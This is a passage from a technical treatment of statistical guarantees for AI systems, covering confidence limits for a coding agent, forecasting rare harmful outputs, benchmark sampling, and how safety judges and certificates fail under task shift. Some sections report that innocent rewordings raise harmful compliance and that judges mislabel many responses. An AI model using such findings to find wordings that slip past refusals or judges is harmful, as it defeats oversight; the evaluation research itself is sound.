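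In the first step, the evaluator uses the runs on each sampled task to calculate a lower limit on $J_M$ that is correct with probability at least $1-\beta$. For pass-or-fail outcomes, this is the Clopper–Pearson lower limit on the probability of success. With $\beta = 0.0001$, a system that succeeds in all 1,000 runs on a task has a lower limit of 99.1% for that task.

The second step deals with the tasks. Let $k$ be the number of sampled tasks whose lower limit is below $B$. Theorem 5.1 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $S(B) \ge 1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ solves

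$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-K}\binom{n}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{n-i} = \Pr\left[\text{Bin}(n-k,\,1-\beta)\ge K\right]-\left(1-\frac{\delta}{n+1}\right).$$

The left side is the chance of finding $n-K$ or fewer bad tasks in a sample of $n$ if a share $\varepsilon$ of all tasks is bad. This is the same sum as in the exact binomial bound. The first term on the right is the chance that at least $K$ of the $n-k$ lower limits that reach the threshold are correct.

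$K$ lets the evaluator treat a few tasks as possibly bad, because requiring every limit to be correct would be too strict. With 200 tasks and $\beta = 0.0001$, the chance that at least one limit is wrong is about 2%, which already exceeds a total error allowance of 1%. Dividing $\delta$ by $n+1$ corrects for choosing the best $K$ after seeing the data, but there is no such correction for $B$, which has to be fixed beforehand.

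Suppose the coding agent now fixes 1,000 bugs for each of the 200 customers and never fails. With $\delta = 0.01$, the tightest choice is $K = 198$, which makes $\varepsilon$ about 7%. The company can say with 99% confidence that at most about 7% of customers would have a success rate below 99%. With one bug per customer, Markov's inequality would show only that at most about 7% of customers would have a failure rate of about a third or more. The extra 199,800 runs therefore make the guarantee much stronger, but more bugs per customer can't substitute for more customers. Even if the company knew every sampled customer's success rate exactly, it could not bring the 7% below 2.3% with only 200 customers.

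Schnitzer and colleagues tried the method on a grid world in which an agent has to cross one of two slippery bridges. The chance of slipping varies between tasks, from 20% to 30% on the left bridge and from 0% to 20% on the right. They used 200 tasks with 1,000 runs each, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.0001$, and repeated the procedure ten times. They also certified two simulated running robots whose mass and size varied between tasks, and a robot that had to visit some coloured zones in a set order and avoid others.

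For comparison, they estimated the true curves from 10 million trajectories in each environment, 50 times as many as one grid-world certificate used. The certified values stayed below these estimates in every environment and were closest where safety was high. Ten repetitions are too few to check a 99% confidence level, but the proof establishes it. The experiments are better evidence that the bounds are tight enough to use, including for robots with complicated movements, since the number of tasks needed doesn't depend on the environment's complexity.

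Schnitzer and colleagues leave the move from simulation to the real world for future work, because the tasks there may come from a different distribution.

### Whose average it is

Customers don't all file the same number of bug reports, so it matters whether the average gives equal weight to customers or to reports, the choice that Zakerinia and Lampert describe. If customer $i$ files $m_i$ of the $M$ reports and the agent's risk on them is $R_i$, the task-weighted and sample-weighted risks are

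$$R^{T} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n R_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad R^{S} = \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{m_i}{M}R_i.$$

Sample-weighted and task-weighted risk are always the same if all customers file equally many reports, but can otherwise differ widely. Suppose ten of 100 customers together file 1% of the reports, and the agent fails on half of their reports but only 0.5% of everyone else's. The sample-weighted risk is then 1.0%, while the task-weighted risk is about 5.5%.

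Zakerinia and Lampert recommend the task-weighted risk for a provider who wants to satisfy each client, and the sample-weighted risk for a provider who wants the fewest total mistakes. The second recommendation assumes that clients with a lot of data now will also supply most future cases.

An evaluator can make this choice without noticing. An evaluator who picks 200 reports at random from the whole pile is testing the sample-weighted risk, and the agent in the example would pass all of them 13% of the time. If the evaluator instead picks 200 customers at random (with repeats allowed) and then one report from each, the test is of the task-weighted risk, and the same agent would pass about once in 74,000 attempts.

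Neither way of weighting protects a group that cuts across customers, such as bugs about time zones. If these make up 2% of reports, a random sample of 200 contains about four of them, and even if all four succeed, the upper limit on the failure rate for such bugs is 68%. The evaluator could test 200 time-zone bugs separately, and 200 from each of 49 other categories, but that takes 10,000 tests and covers only the categories that somebody thought of. If every test succeeds, the upper limit on the failure rate is 2.3% for each category taken alone, and 4.2% if all fifty limits are to hold together with 99% confidence.

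### One failure in a million

If the agent handles a million tasks, a failure rate of 2.3% means about 23,000 failures. That may be tolerable if a failure is a fix that doesn't work and someone notices, but not if it is a deleted customer database. After $n$ independent tasks without a failure, the 99% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about $4.6/n$, so certifying a rate of at most one in a million takes about 4.6 million independent tasks without a failure.

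Engineers of safety-critical software faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement for airliners was fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that this is not unreasonable, since at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

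*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test for such a rate. If the chance of failure on a 10-hour flight is $10^{-9}$, one copy of the system would run for about $10^{10}$ hours, or 1.1 million years, on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

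Another approach is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after one bug fix to 0.08% after six. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. Testing is more feasible when a system rarely receives an input and engineers can test it quickly. If an input arrives once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time is 16 days.

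Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion through Bayesian statistics. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, in a particular mathematical sense, the probability that a system runs for another $t$ hours after $t_0$ hours without failure is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

So a thousand hours without failure justify even odds on another thousand. To give even odds on a billion hours, this observer must already have seen a billion without a failure. Much the same is true of the coding agent. Someone who initially considers all failure rates equally likely should, after 200 successes, give even odds that the next 200 tasks will also succeed. The probability that the next million will all succeed is 0.02%.

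Other evidence can help, but Littlewood and Strigini found that it adds less than people hope. If a development method has produced ten sufficiently reliable systems in ten attempts, an observer with no prior opinion should give the eleventh an 11/12 chance, or about 92%, of being reliable enough. Running several independently written versions and combining their outputs by vote improves reliability, but inputs that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the others, so the versions often fail together. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that there is too little evidence and that better statistics can't make up for the shortage.

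Much of this depends on the cost of tests, which has fallen. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and still considered their basic message valid, but noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. Doubts about the test itself then matter more, such as whether the software that marks the answers can be fully trusted. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the idea, which some readers had attributed to them, of a universal limit such as one failure in 10,000 uses, because the limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it.

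Running 10,000 copies of a coding agent in parallel, we could complete 4.6 million ten-minute tests in just over three days. Finding 4.6 million independent bug reports, and checks that catch every failure, would be harder. If the agent occasionally leaves a security hole that no check detects, those failures will go unrecorded however many tests we run.

### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

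A pass-or-fail record also omits how likely the agent was to fail each test. A pass is recorded the same way whether the chance of failure was one in fifty or one in a trillion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the evaluation.

For each query to a language model, they estimate the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a randomly sampled response shows some unwanted behaviour. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one query in $n$ exceeds. A deployment of 100,000 queries will probably contain one near $Q(100{,}000)$, which an evaluation with 1,000 queries has probably never seen. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests a shape for the tail. The forecast assumes that, for large $n$,

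$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-\alpha},$$

and estimates $C$ and $\alpha$ from the ten highest probabilities in the evaluation.

Suppose that one query in 10 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-8}$, and one in 100 has a probability above $10^{-4}$. The exponent halves as the queries become ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, one query in 1,000 will have a probability above $10^{-2}$, and one in 10,000 above $10^{-1}$. An evaluator who has never seen a failure can then predict that a deployment of 10,000 queries will include one with about a 10% chance of failure.

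In their main experiments, a model wrote 100,000 queries seeking instructions for making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used evaluations of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and that share rose to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the probabilities instead of the highest ten.

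The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If 72% of the same forecasts were off by less than a factor of ten, the others must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. In most experiments, the "behaviour" was one exact harmful sentence, because calculating its probability takes little compute. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole responses and checked them for a telltale keyword, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed more often than not.

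The method can reach far beyond the 4.6 million tests, but it gives an estimate without a confidence level. Like the coding agent's certificate, it assumes that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. It also assumes that the tail keeps its shape beyond the data. Butler and Finelli's trend line relied on a similar assumption about bugs. Jones and colleagues had the advantage of being able to check their extrapolation against real queries, but only for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the evaluation. They did not study changes in the kind of query.

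It can take thousands of responses to estimate one small elicitation probability. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce this cost with *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and correct for the alteration. If $p(x)$ is the original model's probability of response $x$, $q(x)$ is the altered model's, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $r$ samples is

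$$\frac1r\sum_{i=1}^{r}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

A harmful response that is 1,000 times more likely under the altered model than under the original is given a weight of one thousandth, so the estimate is correct on average. With 500 samples, the method can measure probabilities of around one in 10,000, and it needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model. It requires access to the model's weights and a judge that can identify harmful responses.

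Their results show that testing each request once can miss harmful behavior. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one response to each of 313 harmful requests, it complied with 1.6% of them. After 10,000 responses to each request, it had complied at least once with 74%. Small changes in wording also had a large effect. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the most harmful of 25 innocent rewordings. An evaluator who tests only one phrasing of a request therefore learns little about how likely the model is to comply when the same request is worded differently.

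Angell and colleagues then estimated the risks of 30% of the reworded requests and used those estimates to predict the worst cases among the other 70%. The predictions were good, but the test was fairly easy. The second group was only a little over twice the size of the first, and most requests probably had versions in both groups because they divided 25 rewordings of each request at random.

Forecasts of this kind do badly when deployment includes a rare type of input that the evaluation missed. If one bug report in 100,000 involves an obsolete database that confuses the agent, an evaluation with 1,000 reports has a 99% chance of containing none, in which case the ten highest scores will all come from ordinary bugs. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) found one case where the forecasts were too low for all eleven language models. They predicted the highest probability, among toxic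 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, that a response would begin with an offensive word.

The paper's remedy is to train models so that their failures are easier to forecast. The training method repeatedly splits a large set of inputs into a small part for making the forecast and a large part for checking it, and penalises the model when the forecast doesn't match the result on the large part. This could make extrapolation more reliable for the kinds of input in the training set, but it can't supply examples of a kind that nobody has collected.

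*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability of another rare behaviour, extreme consumption of computing resources, in ten open-weight models and two frontier models. The estimates varied substantially between models and when the distribution of prompts changed. A figure such as "one in a million" therefore needs a named source of tasks, just as 2.3% does, and the rate of a very rare failure is more sensitive to which source is used. If the obsolete database appears in one report in 1,000 instead of one in 100,000, the agent's overall failure rate may hardly change, while its rate of database-related failures rises a hundredfold.

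## Whether test tasks are a sample of anything

The coding agent's 2.3% limit assumes that the evaluator drew the 200 tasks at random from some source. This requires a *sampling frame*, which is a list of everything the evaluator could pick, and a procedure that gives each item on the list a known chance of being picked. A company with a year of customer bug reports has such a list, but most people who test AI systems don't. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that 17.1% of them used any random sampling and 7.0% relied on it alone. More than half chose at least some items deliberately to cover a topic, and 12.3% just used whatever data were easy to get.

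### Logs, experts, filters and tuning

A random draw from logged reports is the best case. Even then, the limit applies only to the log, which may be a biased record of what customers asked for. Suppose the company deletes reports when nobody can tell whether the fix worked, and this removes half of the reports the agent would fail on but none of the others. After 200 successes, the limit on the failure rate is 2.3% for the log but 4.5% for the original reports. If the deletions remove nine in ten of the reports the agent would fail on, the limit for the original reports rises to 19%.

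A larger sample doesn't help. With 2,000 successes the evaluator would state a limit of 0.23%, but if half of the hard reports are missing, the correct figure is still twice that. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) demonstrates the effect with model responses that people had accepted or rejected, by sampling rejected responses at about twice the rate of accepted ones and then treating the sample as random. The bias stayed as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time, because more data only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

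If experts write the 200 tasks, there is no list to draw from. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, assumes that a benchmark's questions were drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. This assumption makes the formulas usable and is reasonable for testing whether one model beat another by luck. But for the coding agent, the population would be something like "bug reports that these experts might have written", and customers can learn little about their own reports from a limit on failures in that population.

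Benchmark designers also filter for difficulty, often by keeping only the tasks that earlier models failed. Suppose an older agent fails on 10% of bug reports, and the evaluator draws all 200 tasks from that 10%. A clean record limits the new agent's failure rate to 2.3% on those reports. Its overall failure rate could still be as high as 90%, because the test included nothing the older agent could do. The new agent can probably do most of those easier tasks too, but random sampling gives no support for that assumption. The choice of older model also matters. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) discusses results in which filtering made the test harder for every model, but the order of the models depended on which one did the filtering. In those results, a model lost places when the filter was its own pretrained base.

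Filters can also make a test easier. The earlier 0.14% limit, for a clean record on 2,100 items, applies to a Chinese subset of SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, the subset's makers removed items with highly sensitive keywords so that commercial interfaces would accept the rest. The limit therefore doesn't cover some of the questions a safety evaluator would most want to ask.

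A test set that the developer has already tuned against is the worst case. An agent that has memorised 200 fixes will pass all 200 tests whatever its failure rate elsewhere, so the results put no upper limit on that rate. If the developer only used the set to choose among 1,000 prompts, the PAC-Bayes penalty can account for the choice, but calculating it requires knowing how many options the developer tried, which people rarely record.

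### Few-shot benchmarks and the theory they were meant to test

In few-shot image classification, a typical task is to tell five kinds of object apart after seeing a few labelled pictures of each. Meta-learning theory usually assumes that training and test tasks come from the same distribution. In *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, Setlur, Li and Smith (2021) pointed out that most of the popular benchmarks broke this assumption, because they built training tasks from one set of classes and test tasks from a separate set.

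One of these benchmarks, miniImageNet, has 100 classes, with 64 for training and 20 for testing. If every task were a random set of five of the 100 classes, a test task would avoid all 64 training classes only about once in 200 times, so a long run of such test tasks would be practically impossible. Assuming a much larger pool of classes doesn't solve the problem, since thousands of training tasks would then have used far more than 64 classes. Splitting the classes at random, as the designers did, doesn't solve it either, because the theory requires a random split of tasks.

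Testing on new classes is harder and often more useful, but it can change which method does best. Setlur and colleagues compared prototypical networks, which match a new picture to the average of each class, with a method based on support vector machines. Prototypical networks were 3.6 percentage points more accurate when trained on 50 shoe-sorting tasks and tested on tasks from the same distribution. On miniImageNet, where the test classes are new, they were 1.5 points less accurate than the other method.

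The mismatch also affected model selection, in which researchers save many versions of a system during training and keep the one that does best on validation tasks. In few-shot benchmarks, the validation classes also differ from the test classes. In one training run, test accuracy began to fall after the 30th pass through the data while validation accuracy did not fall. From then on, saved versions that ranked higher on validation tasks tended slightly to rank lower on test tasks. On another benchmark, choosing by validation accuracy lost between 0.7 and 1.2 percentage points of test accuracy, when the best versions of competing methods often differed by less than 1.5 points. Setlur and colleagues also tried choosing by accuracy on fresh tasks from the training classes, which worked well on one dataset and badly on another.

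Later work has changed how researchers report results more than it has solved the selection problem. *Meta Omnium* (2023), a benchmark that covers several kinds of vision task, scores systems separately on new classes from familiar datasets and on entirely new datasets, and also holds out an entire type of task. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) develops a theory in which test tasks can come from a different environment than the training tasks. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2023), Shimabucoro, Hospedales and Gouk asked how someone with a single few-shot task could choose a model using only that task's own examples. Every method they tried for estimating accuracy had at least a 50% chance of being off by more than ten percentage points, and the best correlation between estimated and true rankings was only about 0.4.

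Researchers can build a benchmark that matches the theory. Setlur and colleagues took handwriting samples from about 3,500 people, treated each writer as a task and split the writers at random. A company that wants to certify an agent for new customers can split its customers the same way, if it has enough of them.

### Two hundred tasks from twenty templates

Having few test classes makes results unreliable even when there are many tasks. Setlur and colleagues repeatedly drew 20 test classes from a pool of 120 and compared two methods whose true accuracies over the whole pool differed by half a percentage point. The worse method scored higher in 15% of the draws, although each comparison used 20,000 tasks, all of them recombinations of the same 20 classes. With a larger pool of 552 classes, the worse method scored higher 20% of the time, but never when there were 160 test classes.

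An evaluator of the coding agent could make the same mistake by writing 20 templates, such as "this function crashes when the list is empty", and filling in each one ten ways. If an agent that fixes one version always fixes the other nine, the 200 tests count as only 20 and the limit is 21%, as it was when the evaluator used 20 bug reports ten times each.

Usually the truth lies somewhere between 20 and 200. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between outcomes for tasks from the same template, so that $\rho = 0$ if the tasks are independent and $\rho = 1$ if they always pass or fail together. With $m$ tasks per template, the *effective sample size* is

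$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* warns against putting this number into the exact binomial formula, because it comes from an approximation about variances. One alternative that the paper recommends is a *beta-binomial* model, which gives each template its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. For 200 successes on 20 templates, the limits at 99% confidence are:

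| Correlation within a template | Effective sample size | Limit using the effective sample size | Limit using the beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 105 | 4.3% | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 36 | 11.9% | 7.7% |
| 1 | 20 | 20.6% | 20.6% |

The shortcut is too pessimistic in the middle rows. But an evaluator can't tell from a clean record which row applies, because without any failures there is no way to see whether failures cluster. To avoid guessing, the evaluator can keep one task from each template, which leaves 20 independent draws and a limit of 21%. Even this assumes that the 20 templates are a random sample from a larger set.

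Clustering has large effects in real benchmarks. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that accounting for the shared passages roughly tripled the standard error of a model's score, so the questions gave about as precise an estimate as 1,000 independent ones would. For MGSM, which asks the same maths problems in several languages, the standard error was 1.9 times larger. Miller's correction doesn't help with a record with no failures, because the standard error is zero with or without it, and it can fail when there are few clusters. In simulations with clustered questions, *Position* (2025) found that only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

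Tasks can also overlap by sharing data. *Oops, I Sampled it Again* (Lafargue, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines the usual way of calculating confidence intervals in few-shot learning, which is to generate hundreds of tasks from one collection of images. If 600 tasks of 100 images each are drawn from a collection of 840 texture images, each image is used about 71 times on average. The resulting interval for one method's accuracy was ±0.52 percentage points, compared with ±4.50 when no two tasks could share an image. The narrow interval is correct for new tasks drawn from the same 840 images, but most readers want to know how accurate the method would be on other images.

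### One deployment, many distributions

Even a perfect random sample doesn't settle which population matters. Suppose the evaluator has drawn 200 reports from the log, the agent has passed them all, and a bank wants to know how often the agent will fail on the bank's payment software. Of the 200 reports, 40 came from banks, and 12 of those were about payments. The upper limit on the failure rate, valid at 99% confidence for each population, is then 2.3% for all customers, 11% for banks and 32% for payment software at banks. It is 100% for this bank's own payment software, which isn't in the sample.

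Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*. Any single case belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and the frequencies alone don't determine which class to use. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This doesn't help the bank much, because the statistics become less reliable as the class narrows towards its own case. Somebody has to decide how much precision to give up for relevance, and a vendor will naturally prefer the 2.3% figure.

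The choice of unit raises the same problem. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts led Claude 2 to give a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and users receive individual responses. Anthropic did not report how many responses were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response.

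Software engineers handle part of the problem with an *operational profile*, a list of the things users do with a program and the probability of each. If the agent fails on 1% of bugs in web pages and 10% of bugs in databases, it fails on 1.9% of reports from a customer whose reports are 90% about web pages, and 5.5% from one whose reports are evenly split. An evaluator who publishes separate rates for each category lets customers apply their own profiles, but the limits are looser. If the agent passes 100 randomly chosen tests in each of the two categories, its failure rate is at most 5.2% for *any* mix of them, with 99% confidence, compared with 2.3% for one fixed mix. The tests within each category still have to resemble the customer's own bugs.

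A profile is easier to write for a program with a fixed set of functions than for a language model that accepts any text. The nearest substitute is a log of real conversations. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compared 9,089 real user queries with AdvBench and HarmBench, two public sets of harmful requests. On one measure, the benchmark prompts had a similarity of 0.18 to each other but only 0.057 to the real queries. This is good evidence that a clean record on these benchmarks shows little about ordinary use. However, the benchmarks' designers wanted the prompts to resemble attacks, and the comparison can't show whether they do, because there seems to be no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

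### What the judge certificates hold fixed

A paper can define the population precisely. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, certify *judges*, language models that label text (usually another model's responses) as safe or unsafe. Each task is a prompt with its response, and the judge fails if its label differs from the benchmark's, which the paper treats as correct. The task distribution depends on the distribution of prompts, the model that writes the responses (the *generator*), its decoding settings and its system prompt. Lamb and colleagues require all four to stay the same between certification and use. They allow adversarial prompts, provided these arise in use in the same way as in the sample.

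Like the fast-rate bounds for meta-learning, their bound measures complexity by the number of bits needed to describe what the judge learned from the data. They adjust an existing judge through very few numbers, which they then round and compress. For one judge with eight billion parameters, the smallest adjustment takes 80 bits, plus some overhead. A standard fine-tuning method needed between 0.8 million and 28 million bits on the largest dataset, and its bounds were vacuous even with 300,567 labelled examples.

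Lamb and colleagues use the same examples for training and certification, which would invalidate the simple binomial limit. Their bound accounts for this reuse through the description length. They may also try several settings on those examples and keep the best, as long as the description length includes the bits needed to record the choice, which is at most ten bits for a thousand settings.

For five judges, using the method with the tightest bounds, the results at 95% confidence were:

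| Benchmark | Source of the responses | Labelled examples | Certified limit on error rate | Error rate on held-out examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | Ten open-weight models | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | None (prompts only) | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% |
| Aegis 2.0 | Mistral-7B | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% |
| BeaverTails | Alpaca-7B | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% |

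On BeaverTails the limits are within two percentage points of the measured error rates, which is very tight for a PAC-Bayes bound. At best, though, the judges mislabel about one response in six. The held-out examples come from the same benchmarks as the certification examples, so they test the mathematics but not whether the benchmarks resemble real traffic.

The table also shows how narrow each claim is. Alpaca-7B is a small model from 2023 that hardly anyone would deploy now, and a judge's error rate could be very different on its responses than on the coding agent's output. The Egida certificates cover a mixture of ten models, and Lamb and colleagues point out that they do not transfer to any one of the ten. The researchers also removed prompts over 5,000 characters and responses over 10,000 from Egida and Aegis, so those certificates exclude the long records that a coding agent often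 produces.

Lamb and colleagues chose these benchmarks because researchers already use them to compare judges. A company could apply the method to its own agent by sampling the agent's real output and having people label it. If the judge is already trained, a new certificate takes only one pass over the labelled sample. The company would need a new sample whenever it changed the agent's model, system prompt or decoding settings, or whenever its customers began making different requests.

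## When the tasks drift after deployment

The coding agent's 2.3% limit applies to one version of the agent and to tasks from the same source as its 200 test tasks. After the release, customers file different reports, the software around the agent changes, and the company updates the agent. The company can calculate how much some of these changes weaken the certificate, but only if it knows how large those changes are.

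### Task shift and a changed agent

*Task shift* is any difference between the distribution of tasks in testing and the distribution in use. In its mildest form, known tasks arrive in new proportions. If database bugs rise from 10% to 30% of reports, each such bug is three times as likely in use as in testing, and this factor is its *density ratio*. Customers may also submit a new kind of task, such as bugs in a programming language missing from the log. Such a task has an infinite density ratio because its probability in testing was zero.

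Tasks can also look the same while their conditions change. If a library update breaks fixes that used to work, the bug reports read as before and arrive in the same proportions, so the reports alone don't show the shift. Customers who adapt their requests to the agent's behaviour can cause any of these changes.

The guarantee also stops applying when the agent changes. If the supplier updates the model or the company adds a tool, the new system's failure rate can be anything, even on exactly the same tasks. Each new version therefore needs its own test, and the chance of certifying a false limit grows with the number of tests. Suppose the company releases a version every week and tests each one on 200 fresh tasks at 99% confidence. Over a year, the chance that at least one of the 52 limits is false can be as high as 41%. As with the fifty categories of bug, having 99% confidence that all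 the limits hold together requires raising each one, in this case to 4.2%.

*SHIFT-JEV* (2026), which studies language models that make decisions under distribution shift, recommends accepting an update only if it improves results on held-out examples, and then certifying the model again. It used 160 examples to recertify and advises using more when the model is strong. With no failures on 160 tasks, the upper limit on the failure rate is still 2.8%.

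An agent with a memory changes after every task. If each of the 200 tests began with an empty memory, the results don't cover an agent that has kept notes for a year. The evaluator could instead treat a customer's whole first year as one task, but would then need to observe 200 customers for a year to get a 2.3% bound again.

### How much a shift can add to the risk

Let $P_{\text{test}}(z)$ be the probability of task $z$ in testing, $P_{\text{use}}(z)$ its probability in use, and $\ell(z)$ the agent's expected loss on it, between 0 and 1. The difference between the two risks is

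$$R_{\text{use}}-R_{\text{test}}=\sum_z \ell(z)\,\big[P_{\text{use}}(z)-P_{\text{test}}(z)\big].$$

Tasks that became rarer contribute zero or less to this sum. Tasks that became more common contribute at most their increase in probability, because the loss is at most 1. The difference is therefore at most the sum of all the increases, which is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions:

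$$R_{\text{use}}\le R_{\text{test}}+\text{TV}(P_{\text{test}},P_{\text{use}}).$$

The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no tasks in common. A distance of 0.05 raises the upper bound on the coding agent's failure rate from 2.3% to 7.3%, still with 99% confidence. The agent would reach this worst case if it failed on every time-zone bug and on nothing else, and such bugs rose from 2.3% to 7.3% of reports.

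More testing doesn't reduce the added five points. After 20,000 tasks without a failure, the limit is 0.02% for the tested source but still 5.02% at a distance of 0.05. For rare catastrophes, even a small distance greatly weakens the guarantee. With 4.6 million tests and no failures, the limit is one in a million for the tested source but about one in a thousand at a distance of 0.001.

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) applies the same correction to language models that solve problems but may decline to answer. Its first, tighter version adds only the largest increase in the probability of a wrong answer whose score falls below a threshold. This increase can't exceed the total variation distance between the two sets of problems if the model and the checker stay the same. But measuring the increase directly requires someone to mark answers from the new source.

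The total variation correction becomes useless if conditions change for everyone. After a library update that affects all customers, every task is technically new, so the distance is 1 and the limit is 100%. Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained on one source can be expected to do well on another. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, presents a bound from this line of work that uses the distance between the visible inputs only and adds a separate term for how much the correct answers changed. For the coding agent, if the reports shift by 0.05 and the update changes the outcome on 3% of the old tasks, the limit is $2.3\%+5\%+3\%=10.3\%$.

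Certificates for language models fail under shift. In *SHIFT-JEV*, one standard method exceeded its 10% error limit in a third to a half of the tests, although it was designed to guarantee something else, how often a set of candidate answers contains the right one. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) reports that a common risk-control method exceeded a 5% error limit in all ten runs on two shifted streams of school maths problems. The error rate was 5.4% on one stream, an excess few users would notice, but 14.6% on the other.

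### Mismatch terms in meta-learning bounds

The standard meta-learning theorems assume that training tasks and future tasks come from one environment. Jose, Simeone and Durisi (2020), in *Transfer Meta-Learning*, dropped this assumption. With $n$ training tasks from the old environment, $m$ examples of each and losses between 0 and 1, their bound is

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{risk in use}-\text{training loss}\big]\Big|\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{\tfrac12\big(D+I_i\big)}+\text{within-task term}.$$

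$I_i$ measures how much the learned settings reveal about the data of task $i$, and it should approach zero as the number of tasks grows. The within-task term should disappear as the number of examples grows. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new environment's data sets from the old one's,

$$D=\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[\log\frac{P_{\text{old}}(\text{data})}{P_{\text{new}}(\text{data})}\right],$$

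and it remains however much old data the learner has. It can even grow with $m$, because larger data sets make the two environments easier to tell apart. With unlimited data, the bound on the gap is $\sqrt{D/2}$, which is never smaller than the total variation distance between the same two distributions.

Because the average in $D$ runs over the *old* environment, the bound can handle the new tasks that a safety evaluator worries about, but it can exclude nothing when old tasks disappear, which is usually harmless. Suppose 5% of next year's customers come from a new industry and the rest come from the old source. Then $D$ is at most $\log(1/0.95)\approx0.051$, and $\sqrt{D/2}$ is at most 16 percentage points, compared with 5 for total variation. If instead the company loses an industry that made up 5% of its customers, some of the old data sets become impossible, so $D$ can be infinite, while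 total variation still adds only 5 points. Jose and colleagues rule out this case by assumption.

Their bound limits the gap in both directions, so it limits how much worse the system can be in use, but only on average over training sets. They also prove a version that holds with high probability for the actual training tasks. This version replaces $D$ with the logarithms of the ratios between each sampled task's old and new probabilities, so computing the bound requires knowing those ratios.

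Some data from the new environment would help. If training gives new tasks a weight of $1-\alpha$ and old ones a weight of $\alpha$, the part of the bound that never disappears falls to $\alpha\sqrt{D/2}$. But the learner then relies more heavily on the new tasks, which may be few.

*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* has a similar bound with a similar permanent mismatch term. As written, its Theorem 1 limits the training loss minus the loss in use, so it limits how much better the system can do in use, not how much worse. The argument doesn't seem to depend on the sign, so the same limit should hold with the two losses swapped. For systems that learn by trial and error, Theorem 3 limits the training reward minus the reward in use. Because higher rewards are better, this limits how much worse the system can do in use, which is what matters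 for safety.

The theory for rewards also splits the mismatch into its causes. For the coding agent, these would be the state of the code when a task starts, what the agent's commands do, and how the check scores the result. The bound adds up the mismatch over every step, so in long tasks it is very sensitive to small mismatches. If each of 50 steps contributes a divergence of 0.001, the mismatch can lower the reward by 32% of the highest possible reward. The divergence can also be infinite, for example if a command that sometimes succeeded in training always fails in use.

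A separate result covers systems that train on a broad range of tasks and then work on a narrow part of that range. For these systems, adding training tasks that have little to do with the narrow part may not help and can make the bound worse.

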